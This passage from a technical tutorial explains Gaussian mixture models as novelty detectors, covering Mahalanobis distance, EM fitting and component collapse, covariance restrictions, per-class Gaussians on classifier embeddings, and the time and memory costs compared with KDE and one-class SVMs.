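A GMM stores only a few means, covariances and weights, whereas KDE and the one-class SVM store training points. The simplest GMM is a single Gaussian, and each component of a larger mixture uses the same density formula.

### A single Gaussian

A Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries hold the covariances, which measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. Fitting usually means maximising the likelihood, the density that the model gives to the training data as a whole. For a single Gaussian the solution is just the sample mean and the sample covariance:

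$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The novelty score is the negative log-density,

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac12\left[\,d\log 2\pi + \log\det\Sigma + (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\,\right].$$

The first two terms are the same for every input, so only the third affects the ranking. That term is the square of the Mahalanobis distance $D(x)$, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. Ranking inputs by log-density or by Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the same order and the same AUROC.

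Suppose a detector monitors the speed and the power draw of a motor. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, and their correlation is 0.8, because a faster motor normally draws more power. One new reading is (2, 2), fast with high power, and another is (2, −2), fast with low power. Both lie 2.83 from the mean, and in both readings each feature is two standard deviations from its average. The covariance matrix separates them:

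$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2(2,2) = \frac{4+4-6.4}{0.36} = 4.4, \qquad D^2(2,-2) = \frac{4+4+6.4}{0.36} = 40.$$

The novelty scores are 3.5 for (2, 2) and 21.3 for (2, −2). The data have a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal where speed and power rise together, but only 0.2 across it. The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction, giving 8/1.8 for the first reading and 8/0.2 for the second. If the Gaussian is right, about 11% of ordinary readings are more unusual than (2, 2), and about two in a billion are more unusual than (2, −2).

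A single Gaussian has one peak, and the density falls away from it in every direction. Fitted to the training points 1, 2, 3 and 7, it therefore wrongly scores the empty gap at 5 as more ordinary than the training point at 7, as KDE does with a very wide bandwidth. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, give a clearer example with points spread around the edge of an ellipse. A single Gaussian has its peak in the empty middle, whereas a mixture of ten Gaussians follows the edge well.

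### Adding components

A mixture of $K$ Gaussians has the density

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and sum to 1. The novelty score is again $-\log p(x)$. An input needs to be close to only one component to get a low score. Software has to do this calculation in logarithms, because densities in many dimensions can be extremely small. In 1,024 dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian is about $10^{-409}$ even at its peak, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

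Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture has no formula for its best fit. To fit each component, we need to know which training points it produced, but we can only estimate that once we have the components. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts from a guess at the components, then alternates between estimating which one probably produced each point and using those estimates to refit the components.

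The expectation step computes the responsibilities. The responsibility $r_{ik}$ is the probability, under the current parameters, that component $k$ produced training point $i$:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

The maximisation step refits every component, counting each point in proportion to its responsibility. With $N_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$ as the effective number of points in component $k$, the new parameters are

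$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top.$$

The covariance formula uses the new mean. The algorithm repeats both steps until the likelihood, which never falls from one pass to the next, has almost stopped rising.

We can follow this on the points 1, 2, 3 and 7 with two components that start with equal weights, means of 2 and 6, and standard deviations of 2. The responsibilities of the second component for the four points are 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.95. They add up to 1.39, so its new weight is 1.39/4, or 0.35. Its new mean is 5.59, because the three points on the left still pull it away from 7, and its new standard deviation is 2.12. The first component now has a weight of 0.65, a mean of 2.01 and a standard deviation of 1.05. Further passes change the second component as follows:

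| Pass | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 5.59 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 6.07 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 6.49 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 6.91 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 7.00 | below 0.001 |

The algorithm has found the two groups, but the second component has shrunk onto a single point.

### Collapsing components and bad starts

This collapse is a flaw in the likelihood, not in EM, as Bishop explains in *Mixture Models and EM*, a chapter of his pattern recognition textbook. The likelihood is the product of the densities at all the training points. As the second component narrows, the density at 7 grows without limit, while the first component keeps the densities at 1, 2 and 3 well above zero, so the product has no maximum. A single Gaussian doesn't collapse this way, because shrinking onto one point would drive the densities at the others to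 zero much faster than the density at that point grows.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. The default in scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture* is 0.000001, which would give the second component a standard deviation of 0.001. The fitted mixture then has a novelty score of −4.6 at 7 (scores can be negative because a density can exceed 1) and 19.8 at 7.01. The empty gap at 5 scores 7.8. So the default prevents a numerical breakdown but does not make the detector useful here. A useful constant must suit the scale of the features. Another remedy, mentioned by Bishop, is to watch for a collapsing component and restart it with a random mean and a large covariance.

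A component can collapse even with hundreds of points if the data has many dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues note that a covariance matrix estimated from fewer samples than dimensions is singular, so it has no inverse. With 500 points in 1,024 dimensions, the sample has zero variance in at least 525 directions. If the added constant is 0.000001, a deviation of 0.1 in one of these directions adds 10,000 to a new input's squared Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary new inputs will also deviate in these directions, so the detector will flag them.

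Ahuja and colleagues dealt with this using principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. They kept 99.5% of the variance while removing up to 90% of the dimensions. Another option is to shrink the estimated covariance towards a simpler one, as *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) does for a mixture fitted to the internal features of a robot-control model.

The result of EM also depends on where it starts, because it converges to a local maximum of the likelihood that may not be the highest one. If the data form three clusters and two of the three starting means fall in the same cluster, the remaining component can stretch over the other two clusters, and the detector then accepts inputs from the empty space between them. If two components start identical, they have the same responsibilities for every point and never separate.

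Fitting often starts from a run of k-means, a faster algorithm that assigns each point wholly to the nearest of $K$ centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. Scikit-learn fits the mixture from one such start by default, but it can also try several and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. This is risky without a sensible constant added to the variances, because collapsed fits have very high likelihoods.

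### Restricting the covariances

Most of the parameters in a mixture belong to the covariance matrices. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so in $d$ dimensions it has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. Scikit-learn offers four types of covariance:

- **Full:** every component has its own covariance matrix, so its level sets are ellipsoids of any shape and orientation.
- **Tied:** all components share one full covariance matrix and differ only in their means and weights.
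- **Diagonal:** every component has a separate variance for each feature but no covariances, so its ellipsoids line up with the axes.
- **Spherical:** every component has a single variance, so its level sets are spheres.

The table counts the parameters in the means and covariances. A mixture has $K-1$ further parameters for its weights.

| Type | Formula | 12 dimensions, $K=1$ | 12 dimensions, $K=8$ | 1,024 dimensions, $K=1$ | 1,024 dimensions, $K=8$ |
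|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $Kd + Kd(d+1)/2$ | 90 | 720 | 525,824 | 4,206,592 |
| Tied | $Kd + d(d+1)/2$ | 90 | 174 | 525,824 | 532,992 |
| Diagonal | $2Kd$ | 24 | 192 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Spherical | $K(d+1)$ | 13 | 104 | 1,025 | 8,200 |

In 12 dimensions, a thousand training points are ample for one component with a full covariance matrix and probably adequate for eight. In 1,024 dimensions, 10,000 training points split among eight components average 1,250 each, barely more than the number of dimensions. The covariance matrices would be invertible, but their smallest variances would be badly underestimated, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by those variances. Tying the covariances means using all 10,000 points to estimate one shared matrix.

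Diagonal and spherical covariances take much less computation but ignore correlations within a component. In the motor example, either type would give both readings a squared distance of 8, and the detector would miss the motor that runs fast on low power. Several diagonal components placed along the sloping cloud of readings can capture some of the correlation, so it is best to choose the number of components and the covariance type together, as discussed in the section on settings.

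### One Gaussian per labelled class

When the training data have class labels, developers often fit one Gaussian to each class. Each point belongs entirely to its own class, so the labels replace the responsibilities. Fitting then takes a single calculation of the means and covariances, with no EM or starting guess.

A mixture with one Gaussian component per class can score an input very differently from a mixture with only one component. Suppose two classes have means of −5 and 5, a standard deviation of 1 and equally many examples. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, so it gives an input at 0 the highest possible density. With one Gaussian per class, the same input is five standard deviations from either class mean and gets a very low density.

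Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this approach to the embeddings of trained image classifiers. They gave each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$ but used a single tied covariance, calculated from each example's deviation from its class mean. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

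$$s(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

If all classes are equally common, this differs little from the full mixture density. Replacing the sum over $K$ classes by its largest term changes $-\log p(x)$ by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

Their reason for tying the covariance comes from the classifier's last layer, the softmax, which turns a linear score for each class into probabilities. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance,

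$$\log\left[\pi_c\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_c,\Sigma)\right] = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c - \tfrac12 x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}.$$

The last two terms are the same for every class, so they cancel when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $x$, as in a softmax classifier. This cancellation helps explain why a classifier can be confident about a novel input. Its probabilities depend only on how the classes compare with one another, and the cancelled terms contain much of the information about how far $x$ is from all of them.

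In a test with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and SVHN as the novel data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's highest softmax probability. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the softmax probability flagged 32% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis score flagged 55%. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96% by adjusting each input slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it, and by combining scores from several layers, using weights trained on validation samples. Together, these two additions raised the share flagged by more than the switch from softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score did.

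Later work reported that the method was unstable on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that normalising the embeddings resolved much of the problem, which suggests that the shape of the raw embeddings caused it.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings that are not distributed this way. Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found that the two clusters in its final layer had clearly different covariances. Even where the assumption holds for the final layer, the softmax argument does not justify it for earlier layers.

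They then compared tied and separate covariances on the same networks. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and SVHN as the novel data, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.931 at the output of a ResNet, a common type of image network. They raised it from 0.511 to 0.781 at the innermost of three layers in another network, a DenseNet. Tied covariances did slightly better in a few cases, such as an inner ResNet layer with photographs of scenes as the novel data, where the AUROC was 0.843 with tied covariances and 0.829 with separate ones.

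In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) also give each class its own covariance, along with its own mean and weight, and score an input by the density of the whole mixture. They argue that earlier results of this kind needed extra steps because of feature collapse, in which a network gives novel inputs nearly the same embeddings as ordinary ones.

Their remedy is to constrain the network during training so that distances between embeddings roughly reflect distances between inputs. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a score based on the softmax probabilities. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different network. On a harder test with ImageNet classifiers, DDU scored 0.594 with a constrained ResNet-50 but only 0.517, close to chance,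 with VGG-16, an older design without the constraint. *probly* (2026), a toolkit for uncertainty in machine learning, includes the method.

For ten classes and 1,024-dimensional embeddings, the main variants compare as follows:

| Detector | Gaussians | Covariance matrices | Parameters in means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 525,824 |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | 1, shared | 535,040 |
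| DDU | 10 | 10 | 5,258,240 |

Some researchers start with separate covariance matrices but end up sharing one, possibly because separate matrices have more parameters to estimate. The equations in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) give each class its own covariance, but the implementation uses a shared one.

When each class has its own covariance, $\log\det\Sigma_c$ differs between classes, so the Mahalanobis distance alone no longer ranks inputs by density. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 0 and 100 and standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input at 2 has a squared distance of 4 from the first class, and an input at 115 has a squared distance of 2.25 from the second. Although the input at 115 is closer to its class by this measure, it has a lower density and therefore a higher novelty score (5.0, compared with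 3.6 for the input at 2), because the second class spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide.

This mistake occurs in the pytorch-ood library. The documentation in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* defines the score as the negative log-likelihood of a mixture with separate covariances, but the code returns the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions, omitting the determinants and weights. As the example above shows, this can change the ranking, although a comment in the code states that it does not. Using this detector as a version of DDU may therefore give a different AUROC than the mixture density would.

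## What does each detector cost in time and memory?

The time and memory needed to score an input depend mainly on how many things the detector compares it with. KDE compares it with every training point, the one-class SVM with its support vectors, and a GMM with its components. Scoring uses these resources for every new input, whereas training uses them only when developers fit or refit the detector.

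### Counting the multiplications

Computing the squared distance between two points takes $d$ multiplications, one per coordinate. To score an input, KDE computes the distance from the input to all $n$ training points, which takes $nd$ multiplications, while the one-class SVM computes it only for the support vectors. By the ν-property there are at least $\nu n$ support vectors, so the SVM reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of at most $1/\nu$.

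For a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, the term $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ takes about $d^2$ multiplications, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ has $d^2$ entries. A mixture of $K$ such components takes about $Kd^2$. Software usually factors the matrix in advance as $\Sigma^{-1} = A^\top A$ and computes $\lVert A(x-\mu)\rVert^2$. If $A$ is triangular and the program skips its zeros, this takes about half as many multiplications.

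With a tied covariance, the detector can apply $A$ to the input once and then compute ordinary distances to the $K$ transformed means, which takes $d^2 + Kd$ multiplications. Diagonal covariances take only $2Kd$, because each coordinate needs one multiplication to rescale its deviation from each mean and another to square it.

The table works these out for 40,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$, assuming that the SVM has the minimum of 2,000 support vectors.

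| Detector | Multiplications, 1,024 dimensions | Multiplications, 12 dimensions | Numbers stored, 1,024 dimensions | Numbers stored, 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 41 million | 480,000 | 41 million | 480,000 |
| One-class SVM | 2.0 million | 24,000 | 2.1 million | 26,000 |
| GMM, 8 full components | 8.4 million | 1,152 | 4.2 million | 720 |
| GMM, 8 tied components | 1.1 million | 240 | 533,000 | 174 |
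| Single full Gaussian | 1.0 million | 144 | 526,000 | 90 |
| GMM, 8 diagonal components | 16,000 | 192 | 16,000 | 192 |

A full-covariance mixture takes fewer multiplications than the SVM when $Kd^2$ is less than $d$ times the number of support vectors, or equivalently when $Kd$ is less than the number of support vectors. With 2,000 support vectors, a mixture in 1,024 dimensions takes fewer multiplications only if it has a single component, while a mixture in 12 dimensions can have up to 166.

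The comparison also depends on the number of training points, $n$. At a fixed $\nu$, the computation needed to score an input grows in proportion to $n$ for the SVM but does not grow for the mixture. With $\nu = 0.05$ and 1,024 dimensions, a mixture with eight full components needs less computation than the SVM above about 164,000 training points. This figure assumes the minimum number of support vectors. The SVM may have many more, especially with a narrow bandwidth, and the threshold is then lower.

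Reducing the dimension helps the Gaussian mixture most, because its time and memory grow with $d^2$. If principal component analysis keeps 102 of the 1,024 dimensions, about the largest reduction that Ahuja and colleagues made, the projection takes 104,000 multiplications. Scoring then takes another 83,000 for a mixture with eight full-covariance components, or 204,000 for a one-class SVM with 2,000 support vectors.

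These counts leave out the exponentials, one for each training point, support vector or component. The exponentials add little time in 1,024 dimensions, but in 12 dimensions each can take as long as the distance calculation before it. Reading the stored numbers also takes time. KDE's 41 million occupy 164 MB in single precision, and a processor that reads 20 GB per second needs about 8 milliseconds to read them once. Scoring inputs in batches spreads that time over the whole batch. If a large network produces the embeddings, computing them may take longer than scoring them, as it can for the language-model detectors in a later section.

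### Training

KDE needs no fitting once the bandwidth is fixed, although choosing a bandwidth can require computing the distances between all pairs of training points. The other detectors do most of their computation during training.

| Detector | Work counted | 1,024 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | comparing every training point with every support vector once | 82 billion | 960 million |
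| Single full Gaussian | computing the covariance matrix | 42 billion | 5.8 million |
| GMM, 8 full components | one pass of EM | 671 billion | 92 million |

EM often needs dozens of passes, so a large mixture in many dimensions can take longer to train than the SVM. But the mixture's training time grows linearly with $n$, while the SVM's grows at least quadratically because the number of support vectors increases along with the number of training points. Scikit-learn's documentation gives the same lower bound for its kernel one-class SVM.

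The matrix of similarities between all pairs of training points has $n^2$ entries. For 40,000 points, that is 1.6 billion numbers, or 12.8 GB in double precision. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2025) gives the worst-case time for solving the dual problem as $n^3$. Solvers that adjust a few weights at a time can avoid storing the matrix by computing its entries as needed. Memory then grows only as $nd$, but time still grows at least as fast as $n^2$.

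Domingues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling for Novelty Detection with Applications to Fraud Identification*, measured this growth on synthetic data, with a limit of 24 hours per run. The one-class SVM never used more than 250 MB of memory, but it ran out of time before reaching a million samples. A robust version of KDE, which gives less weight to outlying training points, used 158 GB at 72,000 samples and ran out of memory before reaching the time limit. The GMM and the Mahalanobis distance handled 10 million samples in under 5 GB.

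Adding features had the opposite effect. The one-class SVM's memory use stayed below 1 MB and robust KDE's hardly changed, while the Mahalanobis detector needed about 4.5 GB for 10,000 features. One covariance matrix of that size occupies 0.8 GB, so the program probably held several copies. Domingues warns that implementation quality strongly affects the measurements and that their growth is more informative than their values. The KDE result also depends on the variant, because robust KDE stored all pairwise distances, which ordinary KDE does not need to store.

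### Trees for kernel density estimation

KDE spends much of its time on training points too far from the input to noticeably affect its density estimate. A tree-based implementation divides the training points into nested groups and records a box around each group. The distances from an input to the nearest and farthest parts of a box give an upper and a lower bound on the group's contribution. If the bounds are close together, the program uses them to estimate the whole group's contribution. Otherwise it repeats the process for the smaller groups inside.

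In the earlier example with training points at 1, 2, 3 and 7 and a bandwidth of 1, an input at 10 is between 7 and 9 units from the box containing the first three points, so their exponentials add up to less than $10^{-10}$. The point at 7 contributes 0.011, so the program can skip the other three with no visible effect on the score. A detector that only has to flag inputs can stop even earlier, as soon as both bounds on the density are on the same side of the threshold.

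Trees work well in a few dimensions but lose their advantage in many. A balanced tree on 40,000 points has about 15 levels of splits before each point is alone. If each split divides one coordinate, a box in 1,024 dimensions remains undivided along at least 1,009 of them. The near and far sides of such a box are so far apart that the bounds are too loose to help much, and the program opens nearly every group.

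### Approximating the kernel

Another remedy is to replace the kernel with a dot product between short vectors, which reduces the sum over support vectors or training points to a single dot product. There are two common ways to construct these vectors.

Random Fourier features use the fact that a Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines:

$$k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\cos\left(\omega\cdot(x-y)\right)\right], \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal N\left(0, h^{-2}I\right).$$

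The program draws $m$ random vectors $\omega_j$, called frequencies, and represents each input by

$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\cos\omega_1\cdot x,\ \sin\omega_1\cdot x,\ \dots,\ \cos\omega_m\cdot x,\ \sin\omega_m\cdot x\right).$$

Since $\cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b = \cos(a-b)$, the dot product $z(x)\cdot z(y)$ is the average cosine over the $m$ draws. The detector's sum becomes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) \approx w\cdot z(x), \qquad w = \sum_i\alpha_i\,z(x_i),$$

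and the program computes $w$ only once. The same step works for KDE, with equal weights.

Computing $z(x)$ still takes $md$ multiplications, so using $m$ frequencies takes about as much computation as using $m$ support vectors. The method speeds up KDE considerably but helps a sparse SVM only if $m$ can be smaller than the number of support vectors. Faster versions replace the random matrix of frequencies with a product of structured matrices. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo, 2026) describes two of these, which reduce the number of operations per input from the order of $md$ to $m\log d$. In 1,024 dimensions that means roughly $10m$ operations instead of $1{,}024m$, before constant factors.

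The approximation is least accurate far from the data, where accuracy matters most for novelty detection. For two distant inputs, whose true similarity is almost 0, the error has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, or 0.022 with 1,000 frequencies. An approximate KDE can therefore return a negative density for a distant input, which leaves the novelty score $-\log \hat p(x)$ undefined. A detector that only compares the sum with a threshold can tolerate the error if the threshold is much larger than the error.

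The Nyström method uses $m$ of the training points as landmarks. It approximates the similarity between two inputs from the similarities of each to the landmarks:

$$k(x,y) \approx k_U(x)^\top\,W^{+}\,k_U(y).$$

Here $k_U(x)$ lists the similarities of $x$ to the landmarks, $W$ contains the similarities among the landmarks, and $W^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. Substituting the formula into the detector's sum gives a weighted sum with one kernel per landmark, so scoring takes as much computation as it would with $m$ support vectors.

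*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the Nyström method depends on the data, while random Fourier features do not. With the Nyström method, an input far from all the landmarks gets a sum near zero, which is correct if the input is novel but wrong if it belongs to a rare kind of ordinary data that the landmarks missed. If 100 landmarks are chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that they miss a group that makes up 1% of the data.

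Approximation also shortens training and saves memory. For 40,000 points and $m = 1{,}000$, the Nyström method stores 40 million numbers instead of the full similarity matrix's 1.6 billion. *Scaling Up ROC-Optimizing Support Vector Machines* (2025) gives timings for a related SVM that trains on two labelled classes. That SVM could not handle more than 10,000 training points without the Nyström method, but with it, training on about 100,000 took a few seconds and the AUROC fell only slightly. The test inputs had just two dimensions, though, and a given number of landmarks covers two dimensions far better than it covers hundreds.

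### Training one point at a time

Once each input has an explicit vector $z(x)$, developers can train the one-class SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the solution after each training point. There is no need for the dual problem or a similarity matrix. With a step size of $\eta$, the updates are

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\nu)\,w + \eta\,o\,z(x), \qquad \rho \leftarrow \rho + \eta\,(\nu - o),$$

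where $o$ is 1 if the point falls outside the boundary and 0 otherwise. A point outside pulls $w$ towards itself and lowers the offset $\rho$ by $\eta(1-\nu)$. A point inside raises $\rho$ by $\eta\nu$. These movements balance when a share $\nu$ of the points falls outside, so the method recovers the meaning of $\nu$ without solving the dual. Scikit-learn provides a linear one-class SVM of this kind, whose training time grows linearly with the number of samples.

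Suk and Kpotufe point out that this scheme's objective has no curvature in the direction of $\rho$, so the general theory guarantees only slow convergence. Their method, SONAR, adds $\rho^2/2$ to the objective, which makes the squared distance from the best solution shrink roughly as $1/n$. They prove that this solution flags at most the chosen share of ordinary inputs and leaves at least as large a margin between the data and the origin as the original one-class SVM does.

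In their cost comparison, an update and a score each take a number of operations proportional to $m$, the number of features per input. Memory is also proportional to $m$, regardless of the length of the data stream. These counts exclude computing the features from the raw $d$-dimensional input, which takes another $md$ multiplications, or $m\log d$ with structured frequencies. Based on their theory, they also recommend on the order of $d\log d$ features, which for 1,024 dimensions is about 7,100 before constant factors. That is more than the 2,000 support vectors in the worked example, so in that case the benefit would come from faster training rather than faster scoring.

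### A mixture in place of the SVM

A few years before SONAR, Kpotufe worked on reducing the time and memory needed for scoring in the Internet of Things, the household and industrial devices that connect to a network. In *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things*, Yang, Kpotufe and Feamster (2021) wanted detectors small enough to run on equipment such as a home router. They approximated the kernel and then fitted a GMM to the result, combining two of the approaches compared here.

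One approach draws 100 training points at random, lists an input's similarity to each, and multiplies this list by a matrix that reduces it to five numbers. The matrix comes from either the Nyström method or Gaussian sketching (abbreviated KJL), which uses random entries. A Gaussian mixture with full covariances, fitted in these five dimensions, then gives the novelty score.

A linear boundary, though simpler, often stops working after this compression. The five-number vectors do not lie on a sphere as the exact kernel's vectors do, and the ordinary data may surround the origin instead of lying to one side of it. The compression preserves distances between inputs better, so points that were clustered stay clustered, and a GMM can describe these clusters wherever they lie. In a comparison after sketching, the GMM had a higher AUROC than a linear boundary on every dataset shown.

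Linear one-class SVMs still work on random Fourier features, probably because these features compress the data less. Vectors of cosine and sine pairs always have length 1, because $\cos^2 a + \sin^2 a = 1$, so they stay on a sphere. With enough frequencies, their dot products also stay close to the true similarities, which keeps the ordinary data on one side of the origin. Five numbers are far too few to approximate the similarities that closely.

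Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of network traffic. Three came from household appliances in their laboratory: a refrigerator, an Amazon Echo and a dishwasher. Ordinary traffic came from the idle device, and novel traffic mostly from someone using it. For CTU, they compared traffic from two infected Raspberry Pis, one in a botnet and the other mining Bitcoin. UNB contained denial-of-service attacks, and in MAWI and MACCDC the novel traffic came from a different computer than the ordinary traffic. The features were the sizes of the packets in a connection and the times between them, giving 21 to 121 dimensions. Each detector trained on 5,000 ordinary connections.

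Training ran on a 32-core server. Scoring was timed on the server, a Raspberry Pi and an Nvidia Nano, another single-board computer. The ranges below cover all seven datasets, with the number of components chosen automatically.

| Machine | One-class SVM, milliseconds per 100 inputs | Speed-up with KJL | Speed-up with Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 12–13 | 17–22 times | 14–22 times |
| Raspberry Pi | 66–90 | 19–23 times | 18–22 times |
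| Nvidia Nano | 39–51 | 11–15 times | 10–15 times |

They describe speed-ups of 14 to 20 times as typical, and the models took up 17 to 24 times less space. Their summary mentions speed-ups above 40 times, but the largest in the paper's detailed results is about 25. Their poster, *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Novelty Detection in IoT* (2021), reports a speed-up of 51 times on MAWI. The journal version, *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Novelty Detection in IoT* (2022), reports speed-ups of 15 to 30 times and memory reductions of 30 to 40 times.

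These savings depend on comparison with an SVM that has many support vectors. The storage figures on the poster imply about 2,500, half of the training set, which is what $\nu = 0.5$ would produce. On MAWI, with 121 dimensions, the SVM needs about 303,000 multiplications per input, while the compressed mixture needs about 13,000. The ratio of 24 is close to the measured speed-ups. With $\nu = 0.05$, the SVM could have had as few as 250 support vectors, which would have made the compressed mixture only two or three times as fast as the SVM.

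In five dimensions, each component takes only about 25 multiplications, so the number of components has little effect on the computation required. Yang and colleagues considered up to 20 components and found this enough for all seven datasets. They chose the number by using the QuickShift++ algorithm to count the dense regions in the compressed data.

They do not give the number of components for each dataset, but we can estimate it by subtracting the fixed part of the model from the reported size. For KJL this gives about 8 components for MAWI, 11 for UNB, 12 for MACCDC, 15 each for CTU and the Echo, 18 for the dishwasher and 19 for the refrigerator. The true numbers would be slightly lower if the saved files include some overhead. By these estimates, the appliances needed at least as many components as the general-purpose computers, although the researchers had expected simple appliances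 to need few because they have few modes of operation.

Accuracy depended heavily on tuning. In the tuned tests, a validation set of 75 novel and 75 ordinary connections determined the bandwidth. In the untuned tests, the bandwidth was the 25th percentile of the distances between training points. The paper gives the mixtures' AUROC as a fraction of the SVM's, and the table converts these fractions back to AUROC values.

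| Dataset | SVM, tuned | KJL, tuned | Nyström, tuned | SVM, untuned | KJL, untuned | Nyström, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNB | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| CTU | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MAWI | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MACCDC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Refrigerator | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Amazon Echo | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
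| Dishwasher | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With tuning, the mixtures roughly matched the SVM or did better, except on MAWI. The compression may have produced the large gain on UNB by removing irrelevant detail, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Without tuning, both mixtures did far worse than chance on MAWI, where the SVM was nearly perfect.

The likely cause is the bandwidth. An input far from all 100 sampled points has similarities close to zero, so its five-number vector is close to the origin. If the bandwidth is narrow, many ordinary inputs are also near the origin, and the mixture places a dense component there. Every distant input then gets a high density. The exact SVM avoids this problem because its sum falls towards zero far from the data, and a low sum always counts as novel.

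### Measurements as the training set grows

Asulba, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Training Set Size on Resource Usage of Machine Learning Models*, compared a one-class SVM with a single Gaussian on features of network connections. The Gaussian detector was scikit-learn's Elliptic Envelope, which limits the influence of outliers when fitting the mean and covariance. The study was aimed at home internet gateways, but they took the measurements on a desktop computer with a four-core processor.

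| Training points | SVM, microseconds per input | Gaussian, microseconds per input | SVM, model size | Gaussian, model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 3.3 kB | 91 kB |
| 100,000 | 7.3 | 0.76 | 40 kB | 1 MB |
| 300,000 | 25 | 0.75 | 114 kB | 2.9 MB |
| 600,000 | 41 | 0.85 | 261 kB | 6.7 MB |

The times are consistent with the operation counts. For the larger training sets, Asulba and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.001, which requires at least 100 support vectors for 100,000 training points and 600 for 600,000. The data had about 40 features, so one Gaussian should take about as much computation as 40 support vectors. The SVM was faster with 4,000 training points, where it could use very few support vectors, and slower in all the larger tests.

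This SVM needed far fewer support vectors for 600,000 connections than the one in the IoT experiments needed for 5,000. Despite its small $\nu$, it detected about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of ordinary connections, although many of the attacks were floods and scans, which differ sharply from normal traffic.

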